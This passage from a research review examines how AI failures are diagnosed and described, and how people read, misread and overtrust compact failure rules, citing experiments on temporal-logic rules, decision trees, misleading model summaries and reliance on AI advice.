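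Human labelers can even blame the wrong component. The public data set that supplied most of these runs includes 58 runs from Magentic-One, a system in which one agent coordinates several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and stopped the coordinator. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of these 25 failures, so a rule learned from their labels could describe weaknesses in an agent that did not cause the failure.

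Doubtful labels also complicate tests of automatic diagnosis. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks each run for ten error types and then selects the step that best explains the failure. The tool matched the labeled step in 22% to 34% of the Magentic-One runs and in 25% to 78% of 126 runs from another system. The Magentic-One range is hard to interpret because so many of those runs' labels are doubtful.

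### Predicting failure from the task

Some methods find a model's weaknesses by grouping the tasks it is tested on. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill that each benchmark question tests. An algorithm groups similar descriptions and repeatedly splits the groups into smaller ones to form a tree. A language model then names each group. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the mathematics problems that involved counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that involved geometry with trigonometry.

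EvalTree reports a group as a weakness if accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold in that group and in all its sufficiently large subgroups. The second condition prevents it from reporting "algebra" when only abstract algebra is weak. The method does not correct for testing many groups, but when Zeng and colleagues checked the results on new questions, accuracy in the weak groups was generally below the threshold, including when the questions came from a different benchmark.

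This is close to a tested failure rule, but the experiments cover models that answer questions or requests directly, not agents that work through tools. Testers can reuse the tree for a new model, but they have to run that model on the benchmark to find its weak groups. A low score may also reflect how responses were scored. In one group of chat requests, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models because many of the requests were toxic and voters preferred models that complied.

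For agents, Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried to predict how hard a task is before any agent attempts it. They used results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks. Their model gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(β − θ))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, and if ability is higher by 1, it is 73%. The researchers then predicted the difficulty of new tasks from features such as description length and the uncertainty of several small language models when processing a worked analysis of the task.

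The predicted and observed rankings of tasks had a correlation of 0.40, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. It fell to 0.23 for tasks from a benchmark the predictor had not seen. In a related test, the predictor picked the harder of two tasks 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on a new one. Both tests held out tasks, not agents, so they do not measure accuracy on new models. The features are also of little use in a readable rule, because an operator cannot act on a small language model's uncertainty the way a driver can act on fog.

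Other reported results look better partly because of how researchers measure them. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that reaches an AUROC of 0.841 on new software-repair tasks using only properties of the task. But Krsteski and Meyer show that when results from many agents are pooled, a predictor that gives every task the same difficulty still scores 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. A predictor that gives every task its benchmark's average difficulty scores 0.806, although it cannot distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

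A prediction based only on the task is the same for every run of that task, so a runtime monitor cannot use it to detect whether the current run is going wrong. However, operators need such predictions to decide which tasks an agent should accept.

They also need to know that the tasks are solvable. Krsteski and Meyer cite an OpenAI audit of 138 software-repair tasks that models often failed. The audit found serious problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks. One such task, whose description left out necessary information, had a success rate of 9% and was much harder than predicted. A rule fitted to such tasks would describe faulty inputs instead of a weakness in the agent, as with the spurious autopilot failures.

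Little of this work yields tested operating conditions. RIMRULE tests advice, the error lists describe past runs, EvalTree's tested conditions are for models without tools, and the difficulty predictor gives scores instead of readable conditions. For an agent like Granite, testers could begin with the CSV rule, write a few hundred new tasks with different files and questions, and count how many the agent fails with and without a dedicated tool.

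## How people read and trust compact failure rules

Even an accurate failure rule can mislead its readers. One rule from the emergency braking tests described fast pedestrians on curved roads, and 69% of the scenarios that matched it were critical. The table shows four mistakes a reader could make with this rule and how far researchers have tested whether people make each one.

| Mistake | Example with the braking rule | Evidence from readers |
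|---|---|---|
| Misreading the rule | Applying it to every curve, although it also requires a fast pedestrian | Tested, and common with rules in temporal logic |
| Taking a correlation for a cause | Concluding that the curve causes the crashes, although pedestrians on curves also approached the car from different angles | Tested in a small experiment on bail decisions |
| Treating the rule as exact | Expecting a crash in every matching scenario | Argued for, with only indirect evidence |
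| Assuming safety where no rule applies | Trusting the brakes completely on straight roads | Partly tested, in an experiment with few failures outside the rules |

Engineers can also make mistakes before they have a rule to read, when they look at a group of failures and describe it in words.

### Checking rules in temporal logic

The rules about aircraft encounters used temporal operators such as "at some point" and "at all times". Researchers often call such rules interpretable. In *STL* (short for signal temporal logic), Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. None of the 25 they found had tested it on anyone other than the authors.

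They then tested it themselves with 62 adults. Most came from the general public, and some were researchers in formal methods, the field that develops such logics. Each participant saw a grid with a robot, a flag and sometimes stationary opponents, and a rule restricting the robot's path. To win, the robot had to fetch the flag and bring it home without getting caught. Participants had to say whether every path that obeys the rule wins, some path that obeys it loses, or no path can obey it.

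On average, participants answered 13.6 of 30 questions correctly, or 45%. Guessing at random would give 33%, and always answering that every path wins would give about 50%, because that was true for half of the rules. Participants leaned toward that answer. They were usually right when a rule guaranteed a win and usually wrong when it allowed a loss. Approving a rule that permits a failure is the worse kind of error for safety. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning path and stopped when they found it.

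Each rule appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. Translating a formula into English, as the software for the aircraft rules does, may therefore make it more pleasant to read without making it easier to check.

Participants who knew more about formal methods tended to score somewhat higher. But the 13 who called themselves familiar with the field were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers, so a team could not have used their confidence to decide which answers to double-check.

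Readers of a failure rule often have an easier task, because they may only need to decide whether one recorded run matches it. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed another team's data on how well people who had studied or worked with temporal logic did this task. These people did better than the participants in the grid experiment, though they also had only two answers to choose from. They had more trouble with runs that did not match the rule, and in one round their answers about these runs were not significantly more often right than wrong.

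A follow-up with the same short title, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried a teaching method in which learners work through examples themselves. Its 55 participants only had to decide whether a rule guaranteed a win. Before answering, two of the groups had to draw paths that obeyed the rule, either three winning paths for a "yes" or one losing path for a "no". Software told one of these groups whether its paths obeyed the rule.

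| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The differences between the groups were not significant, but with only about 15 people per group in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 10 percentage points. Even with an improvement that large, people would have been wrong more than a quarter of the time.

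The drawings also show how examples can mislead. In the group without feedback, a third of the paths broke the rule, so many people had misread it. But when a rule allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. Three winning paths do not rule out a losing one, so these participants took false reassurance from correct examples. One participant did better by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for such cases and show them to the reader, but they did not test this.

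### Trees, text and programs

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) found that the format of rules can matter when people only have to predict what a system will do next. In the study, 231 people watched short videos of a simulated car on a three-lane highway and predicted its next actions. They answered the same four questions twice, first without and then with a description of the car's decision rules. Everyone received the same rules in one of four formats: a decision tree, plain text, simplified text with indentation, or a short program of if-else statements.

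People given the tree predicted the car's actions best. In the study's statistical model, their advantage over readers of either text was a little more than one correct answer out of four. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. Trust did not differ significantly between formats. Teams that choose a format by user preference could therefore pick one that users understand less well.

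The less computer science participants knew, the better the simplified text did compared with the tree and the program. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task.

These results are compatible with the grid experiment, where the format made no significant difference. To predict the car's next move, a reader can follow only one branch of the tree. To approve a rule for the robot, the reader has to consider every path the rule allows, and none of the formats listed those paths. Trees may therefore help an operator check whether a rule applies right now, but be less helpful to a safety engineer who has to judge everything the rule permits.

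The rules for the car were also exact, because the tree was the car's actual decision procedure. Readers were right to expect the car to follow them every time. A failure rule with a precision of 69% has to be read differently, because 31% of the cases it covers are not failures. This experiment did not test how people read such rules.

### Putting a weak group into words

Some of the search methods for image recognition return groups of pictures without a rule, so people have to describe what the pictures have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often such descriptions are correct, using 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. The model had to detect objects such as airplanes, giraffes and broccoli in everyday photos.

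For each of 12 groups of 20 images, each student wrote a description of where the model seemed to do badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then looked for up to 40 images that matched each description, whether or not they belonged to the original group. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

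The students wrote 180 descriptions, and the researchers found enough matching images to check 136 of them. Of those, 51% were correct, though the share depended on where the images came from.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Still, the order differs from that in the benchmark described earlier, where PlaneSpot found more of the planted weaknesses than Domino. A method that recovers known groups well may not be the best at helping people describe unknown ones.

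The students could not judge whether a description was correct by how well it fitted the images. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two algorithms. As in the earlier example of zebras with people, a search for errors can pick out just the failures from a kind of image that the model usually gets right. Johnson and colleagues think the algorithms tend to cause this problem because they look for groups with many errors.

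Readers also drew different conclusions from the same group. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups from the algorithms. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. If only one engineer examines a group, the conclusion may therefore depend on which engineer it is.

The 51% figure is uncertain because accuracy measured on only 15 matching images can easily be off by 10 percentage points, enough to put some descriptions on the wrong side of the threshold. The 44 descriptions that the researchers could not check may include the most specific ones, which are often the most interesting to a tester.

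A written rule gives everyone the same words and lets testers count all the matching cases. But engineers often reword a rule or guess at the reason behind it, and the new version needs its own test. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool for this testing. It takes a condition in words and tries to collect every matching example, so an engineer can measure the error rate on the whole group instead of on selected failures.

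### Rules that hide what a model uses

A set of rules can match a model's behavior almost perfectly and still give the wrong idea of what the model responds to. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately created such rules for a model that predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They showed the rules to law students.

The researchers first asked 47 students which features such a model should and should not use. Almost everyone objected to using race and gender. The most popular features were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two popular features.

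Next, they wrote three sets of rules to summarize the model. Each set matched the model's predictions in at least 97% of cases, but the sets mentioned different features. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each student saw either the model's real rules or one of the summaries, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would deploy it |
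|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| A summary with race, gender and the two popular features | 98.9% | 10% |
| A summary with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| A summary with only the two popular features out of these four | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten students, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance. The students' written reasons also show that they mainly looked for race and gender.

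The trick works because features overlap, so a summary can replace a feature the model uses with related ones and still agree with the model almost every time. A rule learner can make such a substitution by accident, as when the car detection rules used a map coordinate in place of distance.

Someone with an interest in the outcome could also deliberately substitute one rule for another. Suppose the unlit roads and the rural roads in a set of driving tests are nearly all the same roads. "The road is rural" and "the road is unlit" would then match almost the same failures. A manufacturer that wanted to sell cars in cities could publish the rule about rural roads, and readers might conclude that unlit city streets are safe.

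All the students had been warned that the rules showed correlations, not causes. The warning was clearly not enough, but because everyone received it, the experiment does not show whether it helped at all.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tried a stronger remedy with the six students who had not taken part in the main experiment. These students could explore different summaries, such as by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is encouraging, but six people are too few for a firm conclusion. The remedy also requires readers to know what to ask about. The students already suspected that race and gender might matter, but an engineer may not think to ask about shadows on a runway.

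### Knowing when to rely on a system

A failure rule helps users decide when to follow a system and when to override it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* with 225 people, who had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. In each task, some participants worked alone, some saw an AI assistant's answers, and some also saw short notes about its weaknesses.

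The researchers chose the assistant's answers to control its errors. They told everyone who used it that it was 90% accurate. Each person saw 30 cases. Twenty were ordinary, and the assistant was right on 95% of them. Another five came from a group on which it was right 40% of the time, and the last five came from a group on which it was right 20% of the time. In the review task, these groups were reviews with fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The notes appeared only on these ten cases and gave the assistant's accuracy or how often it confused two categories.

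For reviews and birds, people with the assistant and the notes were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone, but not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the assistant without notes. For satellite images there was no significant difference, probably because people were already right about 90% of the time without help.

The notes clearly helped with one of the six weak groups, two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the assistant's answers did worse on these birds than people who worked alone. The notes removed this disadvantage because participants could tell the woodpeckers apart once they knew that the assistant often could not.

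The notes did not significantly help participants with the groups of reviews where the assistant did poorly. Each review is either real or fake, so if the assistant is right about only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, doing the opposite of what it suggests gives the right answer 80% of the time. Participants evidently did not make full use of this strategy. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the assistant even when they knew it was probably wrong. A failure rate may therefore be more useful when it comes with advice on what to do.

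The researchers also concluded that the notes made people rely more on the assistant when no note appeared. The evidence is weak, because people with and without notes did not differ significantly on the ordinary cases. If the effect is real, it helped here because the assistant was right on 95% of those cases. When rules come from real tests, the cases that match no rule also include undiscovered failures.

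A made-up example shows when extra reliance becomes harmful. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a user without rules checks half of the cases at random. If the user recognizes every error they check, they catch about 50. With rules, the user checks every case that matches a rule but only one in ten of the others.

| Errors that match a rule | Errors caught among matching cases | Errors caught among other cases | Total caught |
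|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| 30 of 100 | 30 | 7 | 37 |

In the second case, the user catches fewer errors than without any rules. The rules start to help when about 44 errors match them, so their effect on safety depends on how complete they are, which testers can only estimate. The rules may still save time because the user checks fewer cases, but users could mistake the time saved for a safety benefit.

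People can sometimes discover a pattern in a system's errors without a rule. One participant who had seen no notes correctly remarked that the assistant usually recognized the main type of bird but could get the exact kind wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with 577 people on how they react to errors when an AI tool draws diagrams for them. The tool made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, on either easier or harder tasks. People used it less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not discourage them significantly more than errors on hard tasks. The paper leaves open how people react when the errors follow an easily learned pattern, which is the situation a good failure rule describes.

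### Teaching rules before people need them

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, compared teaching people rules before a task with showing them the rules during it. Each rule recommends using or ignoring an AI's answer in a certain kind of case, based on people's abilities as well as the AI's. For example, if the AI is wrong 30% of the time on some kind of image but people are wrong 50% of the time, a failure rule might warn against the AI even though people would do better to use it.

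An algorithm finds these rules by looking for groups of similar cases in which people would do better by relying on the AI more or less than they do now. A language model then describes each group in words, for example as uncongested highways at night. In the main task, people decided whether a blurred photo taken from a car showed a traffic light.

In each short training lesson, a person judged an example and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw the rule for that kind of case, how accurate people and the AI were on it, and more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Another experiment tested the method on multiple-choice questions, with the language model GPT-3.5 as the AI. The table shows average accuracy for about 50 people in each condition.

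| Condition | Traffic lights | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI, rules shown during the task | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with the AI, lessons and rules during the task | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights from 77.2% to 82.6%, the only significant improvement from the rules in either task. All groups had first seen general information about the AI, including its accuracy on several kinds of image, so the lessons helped beyond what that information provided.

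The lessons did not help people answer the questions. Mozannar and colleagues think one reason is that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people already knew when to be careful. When people saw the rules only during this task, their accuracy was lower (69.8% compared with 75.0%) and they took about six seconds longer per question. The drop in accuracy was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but the result gives no reason to expect a benefit from putting rules on an operator's screen.

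It is also unclear how much the wording of the rules contributed to the improvement on traffic lights. Participants whose lessons were based on Domino's image groups, with examples and feedback but no descriptions, reached 80.4%, compared with 82.6% for those given written rules. This gap is small enough to be due to chance, and it could also come from the different image groups rather than the written rules.

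The written rules were also only approximate. Software assigned images to a group by their position in a mathematical representation, not by their match to its description, so a person who remembered "uncongested highways at night" might apply the advice to photos outside the group. Abstract states in reinforcement learning had the same problem, because precision was measured for the original rule and not for its translation.

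### Warnings, confidence and counts

The warning to the law students did not prevent high trust, and warnings have had mixed results in experiments with language models. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a randomized experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems or estimated numbers from images. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced excessive reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Some participants became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the AI.

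A warning can reduce excessive reliance by making people more suspicious of everything. Suppose people follow all 100 of a system's answers, 75 of which are correct. If a warning makes them reject 20 answers at random, they will reject about 5 wrong answers and 15 correct ones. A good failure rule should do better because it tells people which answers to question.

The opposite effect can make a method look better than it is. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts a decision as appropriate if a person follows correct advice or overrides incorrect advice. The share of appropriate decisions was 61.8% when people received a single piece of advice, and 66.9% when the AI also gave separate advice for each type of input and explained its advice in words. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so a person who always followed it would have scored 75%. The score can therefore rise because people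 follow the AI more often, even if they get no better at spotting its errors. Tests of failure rules should report separately how often people follow correct outputs and how often they catch wrong ones.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes several studies and concludes that some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on language models appropriately, while others do not. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people were better at following correct suggestions and rejecting incorrect ones when the AI showed its confidence or asked them questions. Showing the AI's past performance helped less and probably led people to rely on the AI more even when it was wrong.

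This result suggests that printing counts next to each rule may not fix the problem. "159 of 230 matching scenarios were critical" is more informative than "the system fails on curves", and it should discourage readers from treating the rule as exact. But participants in the review task saw accuracy figures and still did not use them well. The traffic-light lessons also included accuracy figures, but people saw them together with examples and feedback, so the experiment does not show whether the figures helped.

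None of these experiments varied the number of cases behind a percentage. This matters for rules such as the one that had 100% precision but was based on only two aircraft encounters. Researchers could show some readers "2 of 2" and others "200 of 200", then ask how many of the next 100 matching runs they expect to fail. If both groups gave similar answers, showing the counts would not be enough to keep readers from overtrusting rules based on few cases.

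### Exceptions and untested conditions

Examples that contradict a rule may help more than further examples that fit it. Johnson and colleagues propose that tools should search for such counterexamples, since most existing tools retrieve images similar to those an engineer already has in mind. For the rule "broccoli on pizza", the tool would look for pizzas on which the model did find the broccoli. The experiment with the students did not include such a search, though one student asked for a way to retrieve other images to see how good a description was.

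Some evidence suggests that counterexamples improve the wording of rules. In Mozannar and colleagues' method, a language model reads short texts, such as image captions, about cases inside and outside a group and drafts a description of the group. After each draft, the software adds the text for an outside case that fits the description well and an inside case that fits it badly, and the model revises the description. For a group of images that all contained apples, the model wrote "fruit" when it read only captions from inside the group and "apple" when it also read captions from outside and revised its draft. An automatic comparison with the correct words showed that the rules became more accurate, but it did not test whether people understood them better.

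A useful exception to a failure rule would be a run that almost matches the rule but passes, or one that matches it and still passes. For the braking rule, a tool could show a slow pedestrian crossing the same curve safely, which might help readers notice that the rule requires a fast pedestrian. A matching run that passes would remind them that the rule is not exact. The grid experiments suggest choosing such examples carefully, because people there drew correct examples and still reached the wrong conclusion.

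Showing readers which conditions nobody has tested is the remedy with the least evidence, but the argument for it is strong. Zhang and colleagues point out that a search cannot be expected to reveal kinds of failure that are rare in its test data, and that automatically written descriptions may not cover every weakness. A list of known failures does not separate untested conditions from those the system handled well, so testers could label each condition "often fails", "tested with few failures" or "not tested".

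The experiments on reliance do not show whether people would use labels for untested conditions well. The study of reviews, satellite images and birds had no untested region to mark, because the researchers knew how accurate the assistant was on the cases without notes. A direct test could use the same tasks but hide a third weak group among those cases. Half of the participants would see only notes about the two known groups, while the other half would also see a label on the untested conditions. The researchers could then measure whether the label helps people catch the hidden errors and how often it makes them reject correct answers.
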